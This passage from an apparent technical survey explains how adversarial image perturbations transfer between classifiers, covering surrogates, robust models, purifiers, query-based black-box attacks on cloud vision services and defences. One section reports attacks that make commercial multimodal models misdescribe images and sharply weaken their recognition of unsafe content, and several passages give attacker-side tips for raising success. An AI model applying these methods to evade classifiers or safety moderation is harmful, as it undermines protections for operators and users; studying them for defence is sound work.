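Attacking four networks instead of one more than doubled the momentum attack's success on ViT and Swin. But the two strongest methods did much better than the ensemble with ResNet-50 alone. MEF looks for a change that keeps the surrogate's loss high throughout a small neighbourhood of the altered image. OPS averages the surrogate's gradient over many random transformations $T_i$ and small random shifts $\xi_i$ of the image, roughly

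$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_{x'} L_g\big(T_i(x' + \xi_i),\, y\big).$$

A change that still works after all these variations is less likely to depend on a local maximum specific to the surrogate. Each variation needs its own gradient, so ten steps of OPS take far more computation than ten steps of the plain attack. Wang and colleagues ask researchers to report the computation used.

The adversarially trained classifier has a higher error rate than ViT in the first three rows, probably because the benchmark counts every image that the target classifier mislabels, including those it would have mislabelled without an attack. The adversarially trained classifier's error rate barely changes between the three weaker attacks, which suggests that most of these errors are ordinary mistakes that the attacks didn't cause.

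An attack that finds errors common to many networks is a poor choice when one of those networks is used to check that the images keep their class. Suppose an attacker has full access to ResNet-50, wants to fool it, and uses ViT as the checker. The plain iterated attack fools ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the photographs, and ViT would pass about 92% of them. OPS fools ResNet-50 about equally often, but ViT would pass only 9%. Similarly, most other networks recognised fewer of Song and colleagues' generated digits when the attack also added noise to the pixels.

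### Convolutional networks and transformers

The ensemble's results suggest that transformers resist attacks made on convolutional networks because they process images differently, but some target classifiers are also easier to fool whatever the surrogate. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, attacks made on transformers often worked no better on other transformers than on convolutional networks. All ten attacks that used a transformer as the surrogate fooled VGG-16, a convolutional network, more often than they fooled PiT, a transformer. One of them, ATT, used ViT as its surrogate. Among convolutional networks, it fooled VGG-16 79.7% of the time and ResNet-50 61.1%, and among transformers, it fooled PiT 68.3% of the time and Swin 81.6%.

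Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested transfer in both directions with one attack. Their surrogates were three small convolutional networks and ViT-Tiny, and the targets were seven larger convolutional networks and ViT-Base. The attack used momentum and averaged the surrogate's gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph. It could change pixel values by up to 16/255. The table averages their results for pairs in which both models had ordinary training.

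| Surrogate | Target classifier | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Convolutional | 77.5% | 27.3% | 65% |
| Convolutional | Transformer | 83.8% | 52.4% | 37% |
| Transformer | Convolutional | 77.5% | 41.1% | 47% |
| Transformer | Transformer | 83.8% | 33.9% | 60% |

Attacks were clearly weaker when transferred from one family to the other, but they still reduced the target classifiers' accuracy by over a third. The last row covers only one pair of models, ViT-Tiny and ViT-Base, two sizes of the same design.

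Differences within a family were just as large. DenseNet121, DenseNet201 and EfficientNetV2-L are all convolutional, but the attack on DenseNet121 reduced DenseNet201's accuracy from 74.8% to 8.5% and EfficientNetV2-L's only from 84.4% to 46.9%. Membership in the same broad family is therefore a poor predictor of how well attacks will transfer between two models.

### Backbone, pretraining and training data

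Ready-made models with different architectures have usually been trained differently too, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of architecture. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) avoided this problem in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* by training every combination themselves. Their models classify pictures of faces as authentic or manipulated.

The study used six backbones (the network designs that extract features from an image), three convolutional and three transformers. It started each one from weights learned on either ImageNet or a face-recognition task, then trained it on one of four kinds of manipulation or on all four together. These combinations gave 60 detectors and 3,540 ordered pairs of surrogate and target classifier.

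For each surrogate detector, the researchers altered 2,000 manipulated images by up to 8/255 to make the detector call them authentic. They counted only images that the target classifier had recognised as manipulated before the attack. They used two attacks, AutoAttack and CW–EOT. AutoAttack is a standard combination of several methods. CW–EOT searches for a change that pushes the detector's score a set margin past its decision threshold and still works after small random rotations, shifts, rescaling and added noise. Both attacks fooled the surrogates over 99% of the time on average, but the average transfer rate was 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW–EOT.

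To measure the effect of a shared backbone, Mamede and colleagues compared pairs with the same combination of pretraining and training data that differed only in whether their backbones matched. They did the same for the other factors. The table shows how many percentage points each shared property added to the transfer rate.

| Property that the two detectors share | AutoAttack | CW–EOT |
|---|---|---|
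| Exact backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Family only (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight effects remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Sharing a family but not the exact backbone added only 4 to 7 points. Attacks from transformers to convolutional networks did not differ significantly from attacks in the opposite direction. Differences in training therefore probably explain part of the gap between convolutional networks and transformers in studies of ready-made models.

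The effects also depend on the attack, so no single number describes how similar two models are. AutoAttack's transfer depended mostly on a shared backbone, while CW–EOT also transferred well between different backbones with the same pretraining or data. Mamede and colleagues suggest that the attacks exploit different kinds of similarity, but they did not measure the detectors' gradients or features to test this.

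An attacker choosing a model for a class check should consider one whose pretraining differs from the surrogate's. Under CW–EOT, detectors with the same kind of pretraining as the surrogate mislabelled 27% to 33% of images, while detectors with a different kind mislabelled only 6% to 12%. Under AutoAttack, the rates were 12% with the same kind of pretraining and 2% to 3% with a different kind. These are averages over all pairs, which were not matched on other properties.

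The kind of pretraining also affects accuracy. On a mixture of manipulations, detectors pretrained on ImageNet scored a manipulated image higher than an authentic one 81.7% of the time on average, compared with 68.8% for detectors pretrained on face recognition. Someone attacking an ImageNet-pretrained detector would get a more independent checker by using one pretrained on face recognition, but that checker would be wrong more often.

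The study trained each of the 60 configurations only once, so its results do not show how much transfer varies between repeated runs, or whether two detectors with identical settings but different random starting weights would share more errors than any pair in the table.

### Ordinary and robust classifiers

Robustness can affect transfer more than architecture does. Awad and colleagues also adversarially trained their surrogates and target classifiers against changes of up to 2/255. The table shows the target classifiers' average accuracy across convolutional networks and transformers.

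| Target classifiers | Clean images | Attacks made on ordinary surrogates | Attacks made on robust surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 26.6% |
| Robust | 64.3% | 48.1% | 13.2% |

Robust surrogates were only slightly better than ordinary ones for attacking ordinary classifiers, but far better for attacking robust classifiers. Attacks from ordinary surrogates removed about a quarter of the robust classifiers' accuracy, while attacks from robust surrogates removed about four fifths. Architecture family still mattered among robust models, where attacks from convolutional surrogates left the convolutional networks with 9.0% accuracy and the transformer with 19.3%.

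Robust surrogates lost their advantage when an ordinary target classifier closely resembled the surrogate. In three such pairs (DenseNet121 and DenseNet201, EfficientNet-B0 and EfficientNet-B7, ViT-Tiny and ViT-Base), the ordinary surrogate produced the stronger attack. With DenseNet, for example, it reduced the target's accuracy to 8.5%, compared with 12.0% for the robust surrogate. An attacker who knows the target's design can exploit its particular weaknesses, which a robust surrogate is less likely to share.

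Awad and colleagues attribute their results to features that many models share. They examined which pixels influenced two versions of DenseNet121 on a photograph of an ostrich, and found that the robust version relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feathers and background. This fits Springer and colleagues' finding that slightly robust networks make better surrogates. However, a few pictures are weak evidence for the cause, and greater smoothness could also explain the results.

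Adversarial examples can transfer poorly between two models with the same architecture if only one of them is robust. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* with an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50, using changes of up to 4/255 and only images that both had labelled correctly. Seven attacks on the ordinary network fooled it 94% to 100% of the time, but fooled the robust one on only 0.4% to 2.2% of the images. Examples made on the robust network transferred to the ordinary one at rates of 1.4% to 6.4%.

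The robust ResNet-50 would therefore pass nearly every image produced by attacking the ordinary ResNet-50 with changes this small, although such small changes hardly need checking.

### How much robust models share

For robust classifiers, Wang, Zheng and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their paper's title, which ends with "One Breach Exposes the Family". They tested a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt, a ViT and a Swin transformer, all adversarially trained. With changes of up to 4/255, a plain iterated attack on one of them fooled another on 5.8% of the images on average. With full access to the target model, the same attack fooled the four on 14% to 42% of the images. The transferred attacks succeeded roughly an eighth to a quarter as often as direct ones.

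The much larger effect in *Defense That Attacks* has at least two causes. Awad and colleagues allowed changes four times as large. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues raised their limit to 16/255, their average rose from 5.8% to 37.2%. The robust models in *Defense That Attacks* were also much easier to fool. A direct attack of up to 4/255 cut the accuracy of its robust ResNet-50 from 60.6% to 13.2%, a relative drop of 78%. A similar attack fooled Wang, Zheng and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 on only 32.2% of the images it had labelled correctly.

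To explain the transfer they found, Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared maps of the pixels each classifier is sensitive to. For each pixel value, a map records the sign of the loss gradient if the gradient's magnitude exceeds a small threshold, and 0 otherwise. The cosine similarity between two maps was consistently positive when both models were robust and near 0 when either was an ordinary model. This measure resembles gradient alignment, except that it counts all sensitive pixels equally.

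They also argue that robust classifiers share weaknesses, because the plain attack transferred between them about as well as OPS (5.8% against 5.9%). But OPS fooled the robust surrogates themselves on only 4% to 17% of images, compared with 14% to 42% for the plain attack, so it may have failed to transfer better because it was poorly optimised. At 16/255, OPS did transfer better (48.5% against 37.2%).

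Adversarial examples transfer far more often between robust models with a common origin. The same study attached four image encoders, the original CLIP and three versions of it with additional adversarial training, to one language model that answers questions about pictures. Attacks made on the original CLIP caused errors in at most 0.6% of cases with the robust versions. Attacks made on one robust version caused errors in 6% to 12% of cases with another, while direct attacks achieved only 13% to 14%. Two of the robust versions, FARE and SimCLIP, had especially similar training, and attacks transferred between them with 85% to 91% of the success of a direct attack. Common starting weights could not have been enough to cause this, since the original CLIP has them too and attacks on it rarely transferred.

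### The same classifier behind different purifiers

Even two systems that contain the same classifier can share few adversarial errors. Wang, Zheng and colleagues put eight purifiers, which clean images before classification, in front of one ordinary ResNet-50. The purifiers ranged from simple blurring and JPEG compression to DiffPure and other diffusion models. A plain attack of up to 4/255 on the unprotected network succeeded every time. When DiffPure cleaned the attacked images first, the network mislabelled only 6.0% of them, compared with 4.8% of unattacked images that had gone through DiffPure.

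An attacker could therefore use a copy of the target classifier as a class check by putting DiffPure in front of it, at least for small changes. Although the copy has the same weights as the target, and so was not trained independently, its errors on these images are almost unrelated to the target's.

This independence disappears if the attack accounts for purification. Wang, Zheng and colleagues computed gradients through another diffusion purifier and the ResNet-50 together, averaging over five random runs for each step. The success rate against DiffPure rose from 6.0% to 63.6%. The average for the eight purifiers was 79.5%. (The paper's 80.4% also includes the unprotected network.)

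These figures are not comparable with transfer between separately trained classifiers, because the attacker had the exact weights of the ResNet-50 behind every purifier. The researchers reply that a shared classifier does not guarantee transfer. Their results support this, since the attack succeeded against DiffPure only 7.4% of the time when the surrogate purifier was a simple averaging filter. The attacker needs a purifier that resembles the defender's, but the experiment does not show how well the attack would work if the attacker's and defender's classifiers differed.

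### Perturbation size and the attacker's goal

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in test setup. The next table gives Wang, Zheng and colleagues' average transfer rates from an ordinary ResNet-50 to ordinary ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin models.

| Attack | Any error, 16/255 | Any error, 4/255 | Chosen wrong class, 16/255 | Chosen wrong class, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterated | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
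| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 0.3% |

The researchers warn that the usual test, which counts any error at 16/255, is too permissive because such a large change may damage the image enough to make every classifier do worse. They recommend a limit of 4/255 or a targeted attack. They show, for example, that a plain attack on a robust Swin transformer fools ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time at 16/255, more often than OPS does with an ordinary ResNet-50.

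The warning is reasonable, but the table does not show how much of the transfer comes from damage to the images. The plain attack on ResNet-50 had the same limit of 16/255 and caused errors on only 6.2% of the images, so a change of that size does not by itself confuse these classifiers. But different attacks produce different textures, and some do more general damage than others. The researchers could have measured this damage by adding each attack's changes to unrelated photographs, but they report no such control. Some of the changes made using the robust Swin transformer may also alter what people see in the image.

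The study lists only 10 steps for attacks on classifiers, while Wang and colleagues' benchmark used 300 for targeted attacks. In the targeted test at 16/255, AWT reached the chosen wrong class on its own surrogate for just 13.6% of the images, so its 0.0% success rate on other networks is partly because the attack stopped before it had converged.

Even with 300 steps, simple attacks in the benchmark were far less successful at producing a chosen wrong class than at producing any wrong class. The plain ensemble's success rate fell from 32.2% to 0.0% on ViT and from 65.3% to 0.9% on Swin. L2T, a stronger method that learns which image transformations to use at each step, produced the chosen wrong class on 41.5% of images for ViT and 84.3% for Swin with only ResNet-50 as a surrogate. The low targeted success rates of simple attacks therefore no longer show what an attacker can do against ordinary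 classifiers.

Every targeted attack except OPS succeeded at most 0.3% of the time against the benchmark's adversarially trained classifier. The benchmark lists OPS at 45.2%, more than twice its success rate on the undefended VGG-16. This result is odd enough that it needs replication before anyone relies on it.

### Which images count

Wang and colleagues counted all 1,000 images, while Wang, Zheng and colleagues kept only the 500 that every system in a comparison had labelled correctly. Both studies used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a perturbation limit of 16/255 and the same collection of attack code, but got very different results. MEF fooled the Swin transformer on 88.3% of the images in the first study and 43.8% in the second. For ViT, the figures were 68.4% and 33.8%.

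Mistakes the models already made on clean images can explain only a small part of this. Under one weak attack in the benchmark, Swin mislabelled 8.4% of the images, so it probably mislabels no more than that without an attack. Keeping only images that all the models classify correctly also removes the difficult ones, which are easier to push across a decision boundary. The two studies may also have used different sizes or versions of the transformers. Wang and colleagues note that newer published weights for the ResNet family are more robust than older ones, so networks with the same name can give different results.

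The image selection also seems to have failed in the purifier experiment. According to the paper, every system had labelled the selected images correctly, but in its results the purified systems were only 87.0% to 97.8% accurate on clean images. With a simple averaging filter, the attack's success rate was 94.2%, but up to 13 percentage points of that could be errors the system already made before the attack.

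Researchers can also overstate success by testing images with the fractional pixel values an attack computes, which an attacker could not save in a standard image format. Rounding these values may undo a small change, so Wang and colleagues recommend saving the altered images in such a format before testing them.

### Choosing with the target's help

A transfer attack should not need the target classifier's answers, but researchers often use those answers to choose a method or its settings. Wang, Zheng and colleagues report how the number of random runs and cleaning steps in their surrogate purifier affected success against some of the purifiers they attacked in the main experiment. Going from one random run to five raised success against DiffPure from 49.0% to 63.6%, so an attacker who had to guess the setting could have done noticeably worse. Picking OPS from about a hundred methods after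 seeing the results has the same drawback, although OPS led by a large margin and was also the best of seven attacks in the second study.

Mamede and colleagues estimated the worst case by using many different detectors as surrogates and counting a success for each image if any of the altered versions fooled the target classifier. They excluded surrogates that had the target's backbone or whose training data included all of the target's manipulated images. With both attacks available, success averaged 64.5%, compared with 7.2% and 19.5% for the two attacks individually when using single surrogates.

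The higher figure shows that weak transfer from one surrogate is poor evidence that a classifier is safe, but it does not measure how often a single attempt would succeed. Under these rules, each image had 60 to 80 altered versions. If each of 60 versions had an independent 2% chance of fooling the target classifier, at least one would succeed for 70% of the images. An attacker who could not see the target's outputs would not know which version to use.

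## What transfer means for black-box attacks and defences

Many companies keep the parameters of their image classifiers private but will label any image a customer sends. An attacker can use even a bare label to check whether an attempt has worked or to train a surrogate model.

### Surrogates trained on the target classifier's answers

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues trained surrogates on such labels. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to MetaMind, an online service that trained a classifier on them and reported an accuracy of 94.97%. The service did not disclose the classifier's architecture or parameters.

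The researchers then took 150 digits outside that training set, asked MetaMind's classifier to label them, and trained a surrogate on the answers. They made new images by shifting these in directions to which the surrogate was sensitive, asked MetaMind's classifier to label those too, and retrained the surrogate. After six rounds, they attacked the surrogate with the fast gradient sign method, using changes of 0.3 per pixel. MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the resulting images. When the surrogate's training started instead from 100 digits the researchers had written on a laptop trackpad, the classifier mislabelled 78.72%.

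They repeated the experiment with digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. After only 800 queries, the misclassification rates were 96.19% and 88.94%.

The researchers had set up these models in their own accounts, and the models were not products in public use. The rates also include the classifiers' ordinary mistakes, which affected about 8% of clean digits for Amazon and Google. A change of 0.3 is large for MNIST, enough to deliberately turn some digits into others.

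These surrogates are trained on the target classifier's answers, including the wrong ones, so they are not independent of it and are poorly suited to a class check. They don't need to be accurate to be useful in an attack, though. The surrogate that started from trackpad digits labelled only 67% of MNIST test images correctly. In a test on 43 kinds of German traffic sign, a surrogate with 60% accuracy produced examples that transferred about as well as those from surrogates with 71%. Training on a classifier's answers also doesn't guarantee shared errors. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma's imitations of generative classifiers did not reproduce many of the originals' errors on adversarial examples.

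### Four cloud services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested commercial services, using surrogates trained without the services' answers. For object recognition, they trained the surrogates on ten ImageNet classes, then applied 180 combinations of surrogate and attack to 200 photographs to make 36,000 adversarial examples.

Deciding what counted as an error was difficult, because each service has its own vocabulary and returns several labels. Amazon's service, for example, labelled a baseball "sports" with 91.7% confidence. Mao and colleagues listed the acceptable labels for each class by hand. They counted an error if none of these labels appeared above a confidence threshold, which they set separately for each service.

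The first two columns of figures below are averages over all the attacks that used ResNet surrogates. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the researchers randomly raised or lowered each value in a photograph by 0.1. They tried up to 1,000 of these random patterns per photograph and stopped if one fooled the surrogate.

| Service | Any error | Surrogate's wrong class among the labels | Any error, random changes |
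|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

The random changes did better than the average attack on every service. They had an advantage, since several of the attacks look for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, but the result still suggests that much of the "transfer" in this study was general damage to the photographs. Consistent with this, Mao and colleagues found that the error rate correlated with the L2 size of the change, with a coefficient of over 0.8.

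They conclude instead that similarity between a surrogate and its target is not a well-defined quantity. Surrogates pretrained on the whole of ImageNet were about 5% more accurate than the others, and so presumably more like the commercial models. Pretraining raised by 2.0 percentage points the rate at which services returned the same wrong class as the surrogate, but lowered the rate of errors of any kind by 1.8 points. If similarity were a single quantity that always helped transfer, both rates should have moved in the same direction. For classifying faces as male or female, pretraining raised both of the error rates they measured.

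These effects are real but small. The choice of service alone explained 64.5% of the variation in error rates on objects, and adding the surrogate's pretraining and type of training data raised this to only 65.6%. Adding the choice of attack raised it to 89.9%. No surrogate architecture was best in every case, and deeper networks were not consistently better or worse. An attacker would therefore have gained little by looking for the surrogate most like the target.

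### Multimodal models in 2026

Attacks on current systems have become much more specific. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures. They altered each photograph so that a model would describe a different picture, chosen in advance. They made the images using three public versions of CLIP as surrogates, without querying the commercial models.

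To measure success, they asked each commercial model to describe both the altered photograph and the chosen picture. A language model then scored how similar the two descriptions were, and they counted a score above 0.5 as a success. This test is stricter than counting any error but looser than requiring one exact label.

The table gives the average success rate on six commercial models, among them Gemini 3.1, Claude 4.6 and GPT 5.4.

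| Attack | Surrogates | Limit | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attack | Three | 16/255 | 81.4% |
| New attack | Three | 12/255 | 67.3% |
| New attack | Three | 8/255 | 47.7% |
| New attack | One | 16/255 | 60.0% |
| Earlier attack (M-Attack) | The same three | 16/255 | 39.7% |

Including four more commercial models lowers the success rate from 81.4% to 77.1%. General damage to the photographs cannot explain these rates, because two other attacks with the same limit succeeded only 2.1% and 0.6% of the time on the ten models. Damage might make a photograph hard to describe, but it would not lead six models to describe the same unrelated scene.

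The new attack was twice as successful as M-Attack with the same surrogates, so a low transfer rate may be due more to the attack than to the models. M-Attack compares images using only the surrogate's final layer, while the new attack uses several late layers and searches for a change that works under many random variations of the surrogates and the image.

The effect also carried over to other tasks. On a set of questions about photographs, the six models' average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 16.1%. In a content moderation test, the share of unsafe images recognised fell from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8.

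When Nie and colleagues amplified the changes to make them visible, they found outlines and objects from the chosen picture. So the models may be responding partly to something that is really in the altered photographs, though very faint. The photographs still look broadly like the originals, and the success measure does not establish what people would see in them.

The attack succeeded on 77.2% of images with GPT 5.4 and on 81.6% with Claude 4.6, rates too high for the models to be independent checks on one another. If both models were tested on the same images, the attack succeeded against both on at least 77.2 + 81.6 − 100 = 58.8% of them. So at least 76% of the images that succeeded against GPT 5.4 also succeeded against Claude 4.6, and an attacker who used Claude 4.6 as a class check would have to discard those images.

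### What an average rate is worth to an attacker

A transfer rate of 30% means that a randomly chosen adversarial example has a 30% chance of fooling the target classifier. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1 - 0.7^{10} = 97\%.$$

However, ten altered versions of the same photograph are not independent attempts, because they all start at the same distance from the target classifier's decision boundary, and that distance varies between photographs. The table uses invented cases with the same average rate to show how much this can matter.

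| Chance of success per attempt | One attempt | Ten attempts on one photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 30% for every photograph | 30% | 97% |
| 90% for a quarter of photographs, 10% for the rest | 30% | 74% |
| 100% for three photographs in ten, 0% for the rest | 30% | 30% |

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, measured how much the success of real transfer attempts depends on the photograph. They trained 101 VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights. One network served as the surrogate and the other 100 as targets. They made 100 adversarial examples from each of 100 photographs and recorded the share of targets that each example fooled.

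On average, an example fooled 36% of the targets. The standard deviation of this share was 0.45 across all examples, but averaged only 0.19 among examples made from the same photograph. On MNIST, the average example fooled 8% of the targets, and the corresponding standard deviations were 0.18 and 0.02. An attacker therefore gains almost nothing on MNIST by trying another version of a digit that has failed. An attacker who can use a different photograph each time gets much closer to the 97%.

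The value of repeated attempts also depends on the consequences of failure. Katzir and Elovici give the example of someone trying to get past an airport's face-recognition system. Even with an 80% success rate, the intruder would have a one-in-five chance of being detected and might get no further attempts. They conclude that transfer poses little threat from attackers who must not fail, because it is "practically impossible" to predict whether a particular example will fool a particular model.

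Their own figures suggest that this is too strong, at least for an attacker who knows how the target classifier was trained. Let $p$ be the share of the 100 networks that an example fools. If an example has fooled one of these networks, the chance that it will also fool another is

$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]} = \frac{0.36^2 + 0.45^2}{0.36} \approx 0.92.$$

The attacker could train a separate network in the same way as the target, test the finished adversarial examples on it, and keep only those that fool it. This would raise the success rate from 36% to about 92%. By the same calculation, the rate on MNIST would rise from 8% to about 49%.

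Katzir and Elovici support their conclusion with a different test, in which they made matching sets of examples on two surrogates. When they left out the examples that never transferred, the two sets gave the same result only 27% of the time. Luck in training the surrogate therefore matters a great deal, but an attacker who tests finished images on practice networks does not need two surrogates to agree.

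The conclusion is more convincing when the attacker does not know what kind of model the target is. For MNIST examples made on a convolutional network, the share of convolutional networks fooled correlated at only 0.24 with the share of random forests fooled, so an attacker who practised on one kind of model would learn little about the other. The attack in these experiments produced images very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, so the average rates are probably lower than a stronger attack would achieve.

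### Surrogates that only suggest directions

If an attacker can query the target classifier, a surrogate can be useful even when few of its adversarial examples transfer. The attacker uses the surrogate to choose a small step, queries the target classifier with the result, and keeps the step only if it helped. Unlike in a pure transfer attack, where the whole perturbation has to work without feedback, these steps only have to be better than random ones, which even weak gradient alignment can ensure.

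Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy*, tested this on target classifiers that return a score for every class. Their search tries a step along the surrogate's loss gradient, first forwards and then backwards, and keeps the step if it lowers the target classifier's margin. If neither direction works, the search tries random combinations of the gradients of the surrogate's class scores until one lowers the margin.

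The table gives results for untargeted attacks with a ResNet-152 surrogate on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. For the first two target classifiers, the attacks could change each photograph by an L2 distance of at most about 12, roughly the distance produced by changing every pixel value by 8/255.

| Target classifier | Success, loss gradient only | Success, full search | Median queries, full search |
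|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 58.6% | 99.9% | 6 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 99.9% | 4 |
| Inception-v3 | 38.3% | 98.6% | 18 |

Without a surrogate, the most direct way to estimate the target classifier's gradient is to change one value at a time and see how the scores respond. For a photograph with 150,528 values, a single gradient takes about that many queries. Later methods without surrogates need far fewer, so a surrogate saves fewer queries than this figure suggests, but a surrogate-guided attack with a median of 4 to 18 queries leaves little room for improvement. Other surrogate-guided methods in the comparison needed medians of 8 to 128 queries against VGG-16.

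The random combinations help because they narrow the search. An Inception-v3 image has 268,203 values, but the gradients of the surrogate's 1,000 class scores span at most 1,000 dimensions. A random direction among all the pixel values has a typical cosine of 0.0019 with the target classifier's gradient. Suppose, for illustration, that this gradient's projection onto the surrogate's 1,000 dimensions has 30% of its full length. A random direction within those dimensions then has a typical cosine of $0.3/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.0095$, five times as large.

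The gain can be much smaller when the target classifier returns only a label. In *Guessing Smart*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) studied targeted label-only attacks on Inception-v3. The attack starts from an image of the chosen wrong class and gradually moves it towards the photograph under attack, rejecting any step that changes the label. It succeeds once the image is close enough to the photograph. The surrogate was weak, since direct transfer from it succeeded on only 9% of the photographs.

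They added the surrogate's gradient to the random steps, alone and with two other aids. One made the random changes smooth instead of grainy, and the other concentrated them where the two images differed most. The table shows the success rate within 15,000 queries.

| Other aids | Without the surrogate | With the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 38% |
| Smooth changes | 57% | 60% |
| Concentrated changes | 44% | 49% |
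| Both | 80% | 85% |

The surrogate saved almost no queries. The median was 5,432 with both aids and 5,485 without the surrogate, and after 10,000 queries the search without it was slightly ahead, at 72% against 69%. Knowing that changes should be smooth helped far more than this surrogate did.

Stronger surrogates helped more in a 2018 contest against robust classifiers, where Brunner and colleagues used two networks, one of them adversarially trained, and were allowed 1,000 queries per image. Adding these surrogates to a search that used smooth changes reduced the median size of the change needed from 15.1 to 9.5.

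### What hiding a model protects

Keeping a model's parameters secret prevents an attacker from computing its gradients directly, but does not remove the weaknesses those gradients would reveal. Papernot and colleagues tested this with defensive distillation, a training method that makes a network's gradients very small near its training images. The fast gradient sign method failed when applied directly to the distilled network, but adversarial examples made with it on an undistilled surrogate fooled the distilled network. Distillation had hidden the directions an attacker needs while leaving the network just as sensitive to changes along them.

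Limiting queries helps against some attacks. Brunner and colleagues' full search succeeded on only 10% of photographs within 1,000 queries, compared with 85% within 15,000. Withholding class scores would also stop Lord and colleagues' search in its published form, because it compares the scores after every step. But a limit of 1,000 queries would not have prevented the attacks on Amazon and Google, which used 800, and Papernot and colleagues point out that several users could split the queries. Nie and colleagues' attack needs no queries until the image is finished.

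Secrecy protects best against attackers who need to know in advance that an image will work. They cannot train good practice networks if they do not know what kind of model they face. Details of how the system prepares an image can matter as much as the classifier. In Wang, Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the attack failed almost completely when the attacker knew the network but guessed poorly about the purifier in front of it.

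### Making the model less sensitive

Adversarial training addresses the weakness itself. Papernot and colleagues tested it on their own MNIST classifier, comparing direct attacks with attacks through a surrogate trained on the classifier's outputs. The percentages are the shares of images the classifier mislabelled.

| Size of changes in training | Size of changes in attack | Direct attack | Attack through a surrogate |
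|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.1% | 38.5% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.3% | 71.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.6% | 10.3% |

In the first two rows, the attacker does better with less information. This should not happen with the best available attacks, because an attacker who knows the parameters can also train a surrogate. The direct attack must have been weak, and its 10.1% would have made the model seem more secure than it was. Testing a defended model with transferred examples is therefore worthwhile even if the defender is mainly concerned about an attacker with full access.

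Adversarial training with changes of 0.3 gave much better protection, but the test used only single-step attacks, and protection fell as soon as the changes exceeded those used in training. How the adversarial examples are added to training also matters. Papernot and colleagues could not retrain Google's hosted model at every step, so they added a large batch of adversarial examples to its training data at intervals. The model then mislabelled 8.75% of clean digits and, after six rounds of surrogate training, every adversarial one.

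Awad and colleagues' robust classifiers were less accurate than ordinary ones on clean photographs. Under attack, they did better only when the attacker had used an ordinary classifier as the surrogate.

More reasoning did not make the multimodal model GPT-5.5 more robust. When Nie and colleagues raised its reasoning effort from none to high, the attack's success rate rose from 64% to 70%.

### Several models with different errors

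A defender might instead combine several classifiers and train them to have unlike gradients, so that no single direction fools them all. The first-order formula shows a limit to this idea. Suppose that the system averages the scores of $K$ classifiers and that they have the same main rival to the source class. If the attacker takes a step of length $\epsilon$ along the surrogate's margin gradient, the average margin falls by about

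$$\frac{\epsilon}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \|\nabla_x m_k\| \cos\theta_k,$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the surrogate's margin gradient and that of classifier $k$. The angles between the defender's own classifiers do not appear. If all $K$ gradients have the same length and the same alignment with the surrogate's, averaging them gives no protection against the transfer attack, however different they are from one another.

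It does help against a direct attack. If the $K$ gradients are perpendicular, their average is shorter than each gradient by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$, so a direct attack on three classifiers needs a change 1.7 times as long. A defender who measured only direct attacks could therefore overestimate the protection against transfer. To reduce transfer, the training would have to lower the classifiers' alignment with the surrogates attackers are likely to use, or make the classifiers less sensitive in every direction.

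Using two classifiers that make different errors helps a defender more if the system compares their labels instead of averaging their scores. The system can send an image to a person whenever the labels disagree. Suppose that 30% of an attacker's images fool the first classifier. If the second errs independently and also mislabels 30% of the images, at most 9% get through. Claude 4.6 must have mislabelled at least 76% of the images that fooled GPT 5.4. If the second classifier mislabels 76% of the images that fool the first, up to 23% get through.

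Independent classifiers also disagree more often on honest users' images, and a person has to review every disagreement. If two classifiers are each 95% accurate and err independently, exactly one is wrong on 9.5% of ordinary images. If they instead both err on the same 3% of images, as in the earlier stop-sign example, exactly one is wrong on only 4%. This second pair needs less human review but is easier to fool.
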